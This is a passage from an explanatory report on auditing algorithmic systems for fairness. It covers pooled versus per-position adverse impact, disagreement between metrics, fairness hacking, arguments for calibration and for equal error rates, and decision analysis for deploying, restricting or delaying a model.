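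The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's selection-rate ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They first pooled all the applications, then tested each position separately.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled ratio | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
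| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

In the pooled data, every group passes easily, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported the same. Position by position, more than one in ten of the positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, even after correction. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. (Some press coverage gives this as 26% of Black applicants, but 31% of them applied to at least one such position.)

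In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Bana explains the difference by describing a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. The table suggests that this is only part of the explanation. If large gaps in opposite directions had cancelled out, white applicants should also have faced adverse impact in many positions, and they rarely did. Much of the difference probably came from averaging positions that had large gaps with positions that had small ones.

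Pooling similar jobs also hid adverse impact. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants narrowly passed at 0.81, but 15 of the 48 positions had adverse impact before correction.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should test each position separately because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. This also seems right for applicants, since someone rejected for a finance job gains nothing from a warehouse model that favours other members of their group. However, testing by position leaves fewer people in each test. The researchers included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 of the 1,746 positions for the analysis of Black applicants.

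That minimum affects the headline figure. If a model recommends 58% of a large comparison group, the selection rate in a group of 30 must be about 40% or less for the gap to be statistically significant. That is a ratio of 0.69, so a ratio of 0.75 would pass. A lower minimum would add positions where only an extreme gap could fail, which would tend to reduce the share with adverse impact. A higher minimum would leave more positions untested. Group size also mattered in Narla's COMPAS results, described earlier, which changed direction when he left out tiny groups.

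Correcting for multiple tests cut the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The corrected figure is the safer estimate for the whole set, but the researchers note that the uncorrected one may matter just as much in enforcement, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

### Ratio or difference

A model can pass a test on the difference between two rates and fail one on their ratio, even when the auditor considers confidence intervals. In the example from Smith and colleagues, the model wrongly predicted death for 8% of the women who survived and 3% of the men who survived. The difference is five percentage points, with an interval from two to eight, so an auditor with a five-point tolerance would record a narrow pass and note that the true gap could be larger. The ratio is 2.67, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.1, so an auditor who allowed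 a ratio of up to 1.25 would fail the same model with some confidence.

### Face recognition metrics that disagree

Face recognition shows how many set-up choices a single test can involve. The system scores the similarity of two photographs and treats them as showing the same person if the score is above a threshold. It makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person.

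The testing company Fime and academic partners compared 19 fairness metrics for face recognition systems. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) reports their conclusion that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. Fime's summary, *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, adds that the right metric depends on the type of bias.

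A small calculation shows how such disagreements arise. Suppose two systems have these false match rates, per 10,000 comparisons, in four equally large groups:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Rates in the four groups | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1, 5, 5, 5 |
| Highest rate minus lowest | 4 | 4 |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 5 | 5 |
| Highest rate divided by the geometric mean | 3.3 | 1.5 |

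*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes proposed metrics based on each of the two ratios. The systems are equally unfair by the first ratio, which ignores the groups in the middle. The second system is much fairer by the second ratio, even though three groups have the high rate instead of one. Neither ratio replaces the list of rates. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) calls for testers to report differences and ratios for each group and doesn't prescribe a single overall score.

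Under the same standard, testers should also apply one threshold to every group. Some researchers instead use the threshold that gives each group its best accuracy. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) warns that this makes a system look fairer than it is. If unrelated people in one group tend to get higher similarity scores, an airport gate with a single threshold will mistake them for one another more often. Using separate thresholds in the test would hide those extra errors. The auditor should test the thresholds that the organisation will use.

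*Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) proposes metrics that compare scores directly, without a threshold. They help a developer who doesn't know what threshold customers will choose, but they don't measure how many people in each group a particular customer will turn away.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) offers much weaker evidence than Fime's paper, which has nearly the same title. Alsayed also found that metrics conflict, but grouped people by the first letter of their names instead of by a demographic trait. The published figures are inconsistent too. One group has a reported accuracy of 90%, but its false positive rate of 5% and false negative rate of 3% would put its accuracy between 95% and 97%.

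### Choosing a favourable test

An auditor who can choose between a ratio and a difference, pooled and separate jobs, two minimum group sizes and three thresholds can audit the same model in 24 ways. Someone who wants a particular verdict can run all 24 audits and publish only one that gives it. Meding and Hagendorff call this fairness hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

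In the first of the two forms they describe, the developer keeps one metric and changes which groups to compare. To show how easily this works, they simulated 100 people with 1,000 randomly assigned attributes and a model that was equally accurate for everyone. Some attributes showed gaps by chance, so a critic could pick one with a gap and a defender one without. Properly corrected confidence intervals are a good defence against this.

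In the second form, the developer keeps the groups and changes the metric. Intervals help less here because the metrics may differ for real reasons. When the researchers simulated a model that was far less accurate for one group, three of 12 metrics, including demographic parity, still showed no bias. In the health survey, four of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. Several of these metrics use the same errors with different denominators, and some of the gaps may be due to chance, so the majority does not establish which group faces bias.

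These experiments show that fairness hacking is possible, but not how common it is. Meding and Hagendorff discuss the COMPAS dispute as a famous example, but say they can't claim that either Northpointe or ProPublica hacked fairness intentionally. An honest auditor can also get a misleading result by accepting a software package's default settings, or by pooling jobs because a vendor supplied the data that way.

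Their main remedy is to choose the groups and metrics before seeing the results, justify the choice, and register the plan publicly. They are less sure whether auditors should publish every metric. Contradictory results can confuse readers, but publishing them can expose the moral assumptions behind a choice. They want any auditor who publishes them all to explain why some didn't count towards the verdict.

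A developer that already holds the test data can run every test privately and then register the one that passed. Registration is more convincing if an outside auditor holds the data, or if the test covers people who apply after the plan is public.

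## Which fairness criterion should take priority?

No criterion deserves priority in every decision. Calibration is the strongest candidate for judging the scores themselves, because a miscalibrated score misleads whoever acts on it. Error rates matter more once an organisation acts on the scores, and which error matters most depends on whether the action hurts or helps people. Demographic parity is easiest to justify where injustice has shaped the outcomes. Before choosing a criterion, the organisation has to check that the model predicts the right thing, because predicting the wrong thing can do more harm than choosing a poor metric.

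### Why a score should mean the same for everyone

Long (2020) defends calibration in *Fairness in machine learning* by describing what happens without it. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. If a court doesn't know this and detains everyone who scores 8 or more, it needlessly detains 20% of the white defendants with an 8 and 40% of the Black defendants with an 8. The court thinks it is applying one rule, but the effect is the same as openly setting a lower threshold for Black defendants. This can happen to a group with any base rate.

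Miscalibration is also a matter of degree. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures it as the gap between two groups' outcome rates at the same score. In Long's example, this gap is 20 points. The paper then combines the gaps at all scores, giving more weight to scores that are common in both groups. An organisation can therefore set a tolerance for miscalibration as it would for any other metric.

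*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues that calibration is the only one of 11 proposed statistical criteria that fairness might require. Hedden imagines that everyone is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses each coin's label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions, and the predictor ignores which room people are in.

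Suppose room A has 12 people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins, while room B has ten with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
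| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but the predictor fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden argues that the predictor treats nobody unfairly because of their room, so none of the failed criteria can be necessary for fairness.

The example proves that gaps can arise without unfairness, but not that a gap between real groups did. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and affects both how people behave and what their files contain. He also accepts that a gap may be evidence of unfairness, and that a calibrated model can still be unfair in other ways.

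### One threshold for everyone

A court with calibrated scores still has to choose a threshold. Long draws on work by Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues, who showed that the best threshold depends only on the risk and on the value of each possible result. Write p for the chance that a person has the outcome, and V for the value of a true positive (TP), false positive (FP), true negative (TN) or false negative (FN). Then:

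value of acting = p × V(TP) + (1 − p) × V(FP)

value of not acting = p × V(FN) + (1 − p) × V(TN)

Acting is better on average when:

p > (V(TN) − V(FP)) / (V(TN) − V(FP) + V(TP) − V(FN))

If a correct decision is valued at 0, a needless detention at −3, and the release of someone who reoffends at −2, detention has the better expected outcome when the risk of reoffending is above 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. The formula has no term for the person's group, so if the risks are accurate and the values are the same for everyone, using the same threshold for every group gives the best expected outcome.

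Now suppose the court wants equal false positive rates, so it raises the threshold to 70% for one group and lowers it to 50% for the other. In the first group, it releases a defendant with a 65% risk. The expected harm is 0.65 × 2 = 1.30, compared with 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 for detention. In the second group, it detains a defendant with a 55% risk, for an expected harm of 1.35 instead of 1.10. Each decision adds 0.25 to the expected harm, and the court detains the lower-risk defendant of the two.

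With a single threshold, error rates differ between groups because their risks are distributed differently. In the coin example, room A has mostly clear cases and room B has only close calls, so the predictor makes more mistakes in room B. The same threshold applies to borderline people in both rooms, but the error rates also include people far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

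Better training will not necessarily help a model satisfy equalized odds or demographic parity. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* proves that scores violate both criteria more strongly as ordinary training brings them closer to optimal.

### Doubts about calibration

Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and wrong for others. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration therefore cannot guarantee that a score means the same for everyone. For example, suppose 400 defendants have a score of 30%, and the police rearrest the following numbers:

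| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| White defendants | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Total | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

The score is correct by race and by sex, but it is ten points too high for Black women and ten points too low for Black men. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group. This weakens the usual argument for calibration, but it isn't an argument for equal error rates, because Hu finds the same problem in other group metrics.

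In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) conclude that fairness requires calibration in some uses but not in others. They define unfairness as a kind of discrimination that makes one group worse off than another.

In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that predicts how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so they watch anything with a score above 50%. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and women's scores are accurate, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. If men's scores are typically 20 points too high, Bob also watches films he has only a 30% to 50% chance of enjoying, and his average gain falls to 0.21. Because miscalibration makes men worse off, fairness requires calibration in this case.

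Equal error rates would not be enough to protect Bob. Suppose the service wrongly recommends films to men and women equally often, but men have a 10% chance of liking those films and women have a 40% chance. If a liked film counts as 1 and a disliked film as −1, each wrong recommendation leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

In the second case, a judge decides whether to grant parole, and the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge sets different thresholds for men and women so that this harm affects equal shares of the men and women who would not have reoffended. "High risk" then means different things for the two sexes, but Loi and Heitz find no discrimination because neither sex is worse off on average.

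The second case depends on generous assumptions. It leaves out the victims of people who reoffend after release, and it averages the harm only over prisoners who would not have reoffended. In the earlier two-group example, the second model had equal false positive rates but wrongly flagged 50 of the 1,000 people in group A and 80 of the 1,000 in group B, so group B is worse off if the harm is averaged over everyone. Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a footnote that averaging this way can change their result. The judge's scores also remain calibrated, and only the high-risk and low-risk labels differ in meaning between groups. The case therefore shows that unequal predictive values can be fair, a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

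### Equal risk for the innocent

Supporters of equal error rates focus on people who have done nothing wrong. Di Bello and O'Neil argue that everyone should face the same risk of a mistaken conviction. By similar reasoning, defendants who would not reoffend should not face a higher risk of detention because they are Black.

Long tries to refute this with an example about grades. A teacher marks 30 essays in each of two class sections. In section 1, 20 essays deserve an A and ten deserve a B. In section 2, ten deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. When the teacher gives a B, it is correct 80% of the time in both sections:

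| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Essays that deserved an A | 20 | 10 |
| Share of those that got a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B complains that this mistake was four times as likely there as in section 1. Long replies that the student has no reason to prefer having been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded the essay the same way. He argues that if nobody has a reason to prefer the other group, nobody has grounds to complain that the procedure is unfair to their own.

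This reply works if the teacher considers only the essay, but not if the teacher also considers the section. Suppose students who deserve an A and students who deserve a B are equally likely to write a certain kind of essay. Such an essay has a one in three chance of deserving a B in section 1, and a two in three chance in section 2. A teacher trying to make as few mistakes as possible would give it an A in section 1 and a B in section 2. A student who wrote such an essay would then have a very good reason to prefer section 1.

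A model can do the same when it knows which group people belong to or can infer it from other data, and models often achieve calibration this way. Long's argument is therefore weakest for models that rely on group membership or close substitutes for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a related complaint, that poor people who would repay a loan may find it hard to prove this because they live in neighborhoods where many others have defaulted.

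Long also explains why equal risk seems so obviously fair. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know which 150 people are short enough to come, but have only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each of those men and women the same one in five chance of missing out. A judge can't hold a lottery among harmless defendants, because nobody knows who they are. The judge can only equalise their risk by applying different thresholds to people with the same score.

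In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) offers a more modest argument for looking at error rates. She argues that predictive values bear on what to believe, while fairness is usually about what to do. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies, yet still recommend treatment because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him of a crime but hold him liable in a civil case. In both examples, the right action depends on how bad each mistake would be.

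Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. She reasons that if a court considers it equally bad to jail a harmless person of either race, very different ratios are suspicious. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

Hellman does not call unequal ratios unfair, because they can also result from different base rates, as in Hedden's coin predictor, which has ratios of 3 and 1. She treats the gap as a reason to investigate whether the data are biased and whether the model is making an earlier injustice worse. This is more defensible than requiring equal ratios, but she separates belief from action too sharply. Loi and Heitz's film example shows that a misleading score can directly harm people who act on it.

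Lazar and Stone, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve that accuracy without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. This test doesn't require equal rates either. A developer can apply it by comparing alternative models, as described earlier.

### The case for demographic parity

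A difference in base rates between groups can be accurate and still result from injustice. If a group's members went to worse schools, fewer of them may be qualified for a job. Hellman says that using such a difference against people can compound the original injustice. Her example is a parole board that knows victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend. If the board counts past abuse against a prisoner, its prediction may be right, but it harms the prisoner again for something someone else did.

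Calibration and equal error rates are both calculated from the recorded outcomes, assuming they are correct, so neither metric can reveal errors in them. Demographic parity doesn't depend on recorded outcomes.

People disagree about whether group differences should be corrected at all. Rahman and colleagues describe one view, which they associate with conservative policy, that these differences are legitimate results of effort, talent or choice. The opposing view is that they result from systemic barriers that society should correct. Both views are compatible with the same base rates, so a fairness metric can't settle the dispute.

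Most people also already accept equal treatment for unequal risks in some situations. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely to carry something forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people consider this fair and would be suspicious of extra checks for high-risk passengers. People accept this partly because a scan is a small burden, and few would accept detaining everyone at the same rate.

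The main objection to demographic parity is that even a perfect predictor would fail it if base rates differed between groups. Equal selection rates can also harm the people they are meant to help, for instance when a bank lends to someone who can't repay. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* criticises comparing selection rates as a crude test that flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones.

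Hedden suggests correcting injustice outside the model. He compares this to keeping a city's rush-hour charge on drivers, which is hardest on poor people, while cutting poor people's taxes. But a bank or hospital can't change the tax code, and if nobody else acts, its decisions will continue the injustice.

Demographic parity is most convincing when outcome records are unreliable, or when people benefit from a favorable prediction even if it is wrong. A job interview does little harm to an unsuitable candidate, for example, but a loan can seriously harm a borrower who defaults.

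### When one threshold is not enough

The argument for a single threshold assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, and in criminal justice they often aren't. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the police catch half the offenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B. A 20% chance of arrest then means a 40% chance of offending in group A and an 80% chance in group B. A court that detains everyone above a 20% risk of arrest is therefore applying a different threshold for the risk of offending to each group, and is much harsher on group A.

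Long accepts this criticism and thinks COMPAS is probably miscalibrated in this sense, because it predicts arrests while judges want to know about crimes. He argues that the right remedy is to correct the scores. Equalising false positive rates could make matters worse, since the group whose risk the scores exaggerate may be the one with the lower recorded base rate. The court would then lower the threshold for a group it already treats too harshly.

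Mistakes may also harm some groups more than others. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. If a needless detention counts as −4.5 for one group instead of −3, that group's threshold rises from 60% to 4.5/(4.5 + 2), or about 69%. Long accepts different thresholds in such cases, but justifies them by the difference in harm rather than in error rates.

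Harms can also accumulate. The formula evaluates each decision separately, but the hundredth needless detention in a neighborhood may do more damage than the first. In that case, a high false positive rate is a reason to raise the threshold for the group. Long also acknowledges this, so he and his opponents may agree on which threshold to use, though for different reasons.

The best threshold also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The lender in the first section set a threshold of 86% by counting only its own. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare. A threshold that is best for the lender may not be best for borrowers, even if the lender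 applies it to everyone.

Researchers also disagree about which members of a group should count. Huq, whom Hellman discusses, would count everyone a criminal justice model affects, because victims of violent crime are often the same race as the offender. A model that wrongly detained more Black defendants could therefore still benefit Black people overall.

Hellman replies with an example about an exam that gives low grades to many well-prepared men. The low grades help unprepared men who didn't take the exam, because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. Her reply is persuasive as an argument about fairness between the people a model scores, but potential victims still matter when a court decides how bad a mistaken release would be.

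### Punishment and help

The same score can disadvantage different groups depending on how it is used. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate and white defendants the higher false negative rate. If a high score leads to detention, Black defendants who would not reoffend are more likely to be wrongly detained than white defendants who would not. If it leads to help with housing or drug treatment, white defendants who would reoffend are more likely to miss out.

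In punitive uses such as detention and fraud investigations, an auditor should compare false positive rates first, because the error that usually harms a person most is taking money or freedom from someone who should have been left alone. False negative rates should come first in assistive uses such as extra medical care or tutoring, where the most harmful error is usually failing to help someone who needed it.

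The best threshold also changes. If unnecessary help counts as −1 and failing to help someone in need counts as −4, the formula gives a threshold of 20%, compared with 60% for detention in the earlier example.

Equalising the wrong error rate can hurt the group it is meant to protect. Long imagines a government that gives cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. To equalise false positive rates, the government would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. Equal false positive rates seem attractive in the COMPAS dispute partly because detention is harmful and the group with the higher false positive rate is also the disadvantaged one.

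Some uses are both punitive and assistive. When an agency screens reports of child maltreatment, a flag may protect a child and subject innocent parents to an investigation. A missed case may leave a child in danger. Both error rates matter here, and someone has to decide how to weigh the child's interests against the parents'.

A positive prediction can be favorable or unfavorable, so it is safer to identify the people whom a mistake would hurt most and then calculate how often that mistake happens to them in each group.

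### Predicting the wrong thing

A fairness metric is only as good as the outcome it uses. In 2019, a study in *Science* examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted how much patients would cost, although its purpose was to find those who needed the most care (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*). Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

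In a simulation that removed the gap in illness, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation did not retrain the model, so the higher figure indicates the size of the problem rather than the result of a particular fix.

The usual tests can miss such a problem. Suppose hospitals spend $2,500 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $2,000 on Black patients, and the program accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000. White patients qualify with four conditions, but Black patients need five. A model that predicted costs perfectly would make no false positives or false negatives when tested against costs. It would therefore satisfy equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration, but it would still turn away Black patients with four conditions while accepting white patients who were just as sick.

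The auditor can find the problem by comparing patients with the same number of conditions, or by testing the model against a direct measure of health. That measure also needs checking, because if Black patients see doctors less often, their records may leave out undiagnosed conditions.

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, explains that accuracy and fairness can appear to conflict when the recorded outcome is a better measure for one group than for another. For example, a model that predicts health needs would look worse than the original cost-predicting model if the developer judged it by how well it predicted costs. But it could be fairer and better at finding sick patients.

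### Choosing a metric in practice

Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter, warns that no one metric will fit every situation. The arguments above still suggest an order in which to ask questions, which an organisation can use as a simple decision tree:

1. Does the recorded outcome measure what the organisation cares about, and equally well in each group? If not, find a better outcome before relying on error rates or calibration. If there isn't one, compare selection rates and investigate any gap, or don't use the model.
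2. Are the scores calibrated for each group? If not, correct them, because the same threshold will otherwise mean different things for different people.
3. Does a flag bring a burden or a benefit? Compare false positive rates first for a burden and false negative rates first for a benefit. If it brings both, compare both.
4. Does the same mistake harm one group more than another? If so, the organisation has a reason to consider different thresholds, provided the law allows them.

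For Amsterdam's welfare model, the first question would have revealed a problem with the labels, because staff had applied "investigation-worthy" subjectively. If the city had been able to fix the labels, the third question would have led it to prioritize false positive rates, since being investigated is a burden. The city instead chose a metric that made the gap between groups look smaller.

A decision tree like this has limits because people can answer the same question differently, and the third question works only if they agree about who bears the burden. The tree also encourages people to think that fairness is mainly a matter of picking a statistic. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that treating a conflict between statistics as proof that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory".

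The tree also starts too late if an organisation has already decided what to predict and what to do with the result. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that begins at that point may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and what would happen without automation. Long, who defends calibration, similarly thinks that abolishing detention before trial is probably the fairest choice in most cases.

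## How can the risks of deploying, restricting or delaying be compared?

An organisation can compare deploying, restricting and delaying a model by estimating how likely the model is to be fair, and how much harm each option would do if it is and if it isn't. The result depends on which harms people count and how they weigh them, so the calculation is most useful for finding out which of those judgments would change the decision.

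### Severity and uncertainty

Decision risk combines how severe a choice's consequences could be with how uncertain they are. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from risk science, a field with roots in the study of dangers such as nuclear accidents.

A fairness metric usually measures only the severity of a disparity, not its likelihood. Suppose two hiring models have the same average selection-rate ratio, 0.85, but the ratio varies more between vacancies for one model than for the other. If the ratios are normally distributed, about 16% of vacancies will have a ratio below 0.8 when the standard deviation is 0.05, and about 31% will when it is 0.10. An employer who compared only the averages would miss this difference.

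Wilson and colleagues examined 21 metrics that researchers use to test hiring tools (the paper's abstract says 22) and found that 20 measure only severity. The other measures the probability that software could correctly guess a trait such as sex from the rest of an applicant's data, not the probability of an unfair decision.

Researchers can put a confidence interval around any of the other 20 metrics, so this finding is less serious than it sounds, but they rarely do so. Of 28 reported results that used these metrics, 21 had no estimate of variability and three had only a partial one. Wilson and colleagues found no study that formally described its epistemic uncertainty.

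They then reanalysed an earlier experiment in which language models ranked résumés for real job descriptions. The experimenters had added names suggesting Black or white men or women, so that equally qualified candidates differed only in apparent race and gender. In the original report, for example, the models significantly preferred white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. An employer could learn from these figures how often a preference occurred, but not how many people it would affect.

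The new analysis looks at white and Black men when a model called GritLM selects the top 50 candidates. The average selection-rate ratio was 0.763, with a 95% interval from 0.759 to 0.768, although single selections ranged from 0.042 to 1. How often the model did harm depends on where harm begins:

| Ratio below which a selection counts as harmful | Share of selections that were harmful | 95% interval |
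|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55.4% | 54.1% to 56.7% |
| 0.666 | 20.7% | 19.7% to 21.8% |

The lower limit corresponds to choosing 20 people from one group and 30 from the other, which the paper gives as the smallest statistically significant difference. The experiment was large, so each interval is less than three percentage points wide. But someone who doesn't know which limit is right can only say that harm occurs between about 20% and 57% of the time, and testing more résumés would not narrow that range. Wilson and colleagues classify the choice of limit as epistemic uncertainty. Research could settle only part of it, because people also have to judge how much inequality counts as harm.

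The 55% should also be compared with what chance alone would produce. If an employer drew 50 names by lottery from two groups of 50, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about a third of the time. If the 50 names came from two much larger groups, it would fall below 0.8 nearly half the time. The ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so a chance gap in favor of either group counts as harm. The 55% therefore doesn't measure the extra harm from using GritLM instead of a fair method. Wilson and colleagues rate the knowledge behind their figures as weak, partly because the experiment left out the people who would normally review a ranking.

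### A decision table

Suppose an agency doesn't know whether a model will produce a small or a large gap between groups in real use. Its tests suggest a 60% chance of a small gap and a 40% chance of a large one. The agency can deploy the model fully, restrict it to cases where staff check every flag, or keep its existing process. It estimates the total harm in each case on a single scale, including the harm that its existing process does:

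| Option | Loss if the gap is small (60%) | Loss if the gap is large (40%) | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 10 | 100 | 46 | 55 |
| Restrict | 30 | 50 | 38 | 20 |
| Don't deploy | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 |

An option's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For full deployment, that is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46. Restricted use has the lowest expected loss, although an agency that knew the gap was small would deploy fully and one that knew it was large would not deploy.

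The 40% is only an estimate, so the agency should check how far it could be wrong. Write p for the probability of a large gap:

expected loss of deploying fully = 10 + 90p

expected loss of restricting = 30 + 20p

expected loss of not deploying = 45

Restricted use is better than full deployment when p is above 20/70 (about 0.29), and better than not deploying when p is below 15/20 (0.75). Two staff members who estimate p at 0.35 and 0.70 can therefore agree on restricted use.

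The losses need the same check. Restricted use would no longer be the best option if its loss under a large gap were above 67.5 instead of 50. That could happen if staff accept the flags without checking them.

Decision-makers can use regret to choose without probabilities. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the lowest loss possible in the same circumstances. If the gap turns out to be large, full deployment has a loss of 100, while not deploying has the lowest loss, 45, so the regret of full deployment is 55. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again restricted use.

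Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which can also be a weakness. If the chance of a large gap were only 1%, restricted use would still have the lowest maximum regret, although its expected loss would be 30.2, compared with 10.9 for full deployment. Under a more cautious rule, which minimises the worst possible loss, the agency would not deploy, because its worst loss would be 45, compared with 50 for restricted use and 100 for full deployment.

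### When is it worth waiting?

An agency might prefer to delay until it knows more. If it could learn the size of the gap for certain, it would deploy fully when the gap was small and not deploy when it was large. Its expected loss would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 45 = 24, which is 14 less than the 38 for restricted use. The loss added by delaying for more data, including the study and any extra harm while the agency waits, should therefore never exceed 14.

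Real studies are worth less than this because they can give the wrong answer. The table shows the value of a study that is equally likely to be right whether the gap is small or large:

| Chance that the study is right | Expected loss after the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38 | 0 |
| 80% | 32.4 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 28.3 | 9.7 |
| 100% | 24 | 14 |

The first study has no value for this decision because restricted use is the best option whatever the result. If the result points to a small gap, the probability of a large gap falls from 40% to about 31%, and if it points to a large gap, the probability rises to 50%.

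An agency that waits must still handle its cases. If it continues with the existing process, the delay harms the people whom that process treats wrongly. In this example, the agency would do better to begin with restricted use and collect data from real cases, provided it can easily withdraw the model later.

The same question comes up when an audit finds a gap in a model that is already in use. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) consider four responses: correct the gap, collect more data, monitor the model, or do nothing. Their rule uses the size of the gap, the probability that it is large enough to matter, the width of its confidence interval and the number of people in the smaller group. In simulations, its false alarm rate was 3.7%, compared with 37.4% for a rule based only on the size of the gap. It also missed fewer real problems (4.8% compared with 16%).

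Fan and Wang then applied both rules to 38 audits of standard datasets. The simpler rule recommended correcting the gap in 32 of them. Their own rule recommended correcting it in eight, collecting more data in 20 of the others, and monitoring in four. Nobody knows the right response in these audits, so the comparison shows that their rule is more cautious but not that it is better.

Caution can also do harm. When serious bias was very rare in the simulations, little evidence accumulated, and a version of the rule calibrated on other data waited too long. Its average cost was 54.5% higher than the best possible rule's. Fan and Wang accept that an organisation may have to act before the evidence is conclusive if waiting would do unacceptable harm.

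### Counting people instead of comparing rates

Producing a single loss figure takes a lot of work that the figure doesn't show, particularly when fairness metrics conflict. An organisation can start by counting the people in each group whom each option would wrongly flag or miss. It then decides how bad each mistake is.

The earlier example, with base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, shows how this works. The first model had equal predictive values and the second had equal error rates. Suppose staff could also check the second model's flags, cancelling half of the wrong ones and mistakenly cancelling a tenth of the right ones. The last row gives invented figures for staff working without a model. Each group has 1,000 people, and a wrong flag counts as 1.

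| Option | Wrongly flagged (A / B) | Missed (A / B) | Loss if a miss counts as 1 | Loss if a miss counts as 1.8 | Loss if a miss counts as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 / 40 | 200 / 80 | 420 | 644 | 980 |
| Second model | 50 / 80 | 200 / 80 | 410 | 634 | 970 |
| Second model, with staff checks | 25 / 40 | 230 / 92 | 387 | 645 | 1,031 |
| Staff alone | 130 / 120 | 160 / 60 | 470 | 646 | 910 |

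Staff checks are worth adding if a miss is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a wrong flag. Between 1.5 and 2 times, the second model is best without staff checks. Above 2, staff working alone have the lowest loss. The people choosing need to agree only on which of these ranges applies, not on an exact weight.

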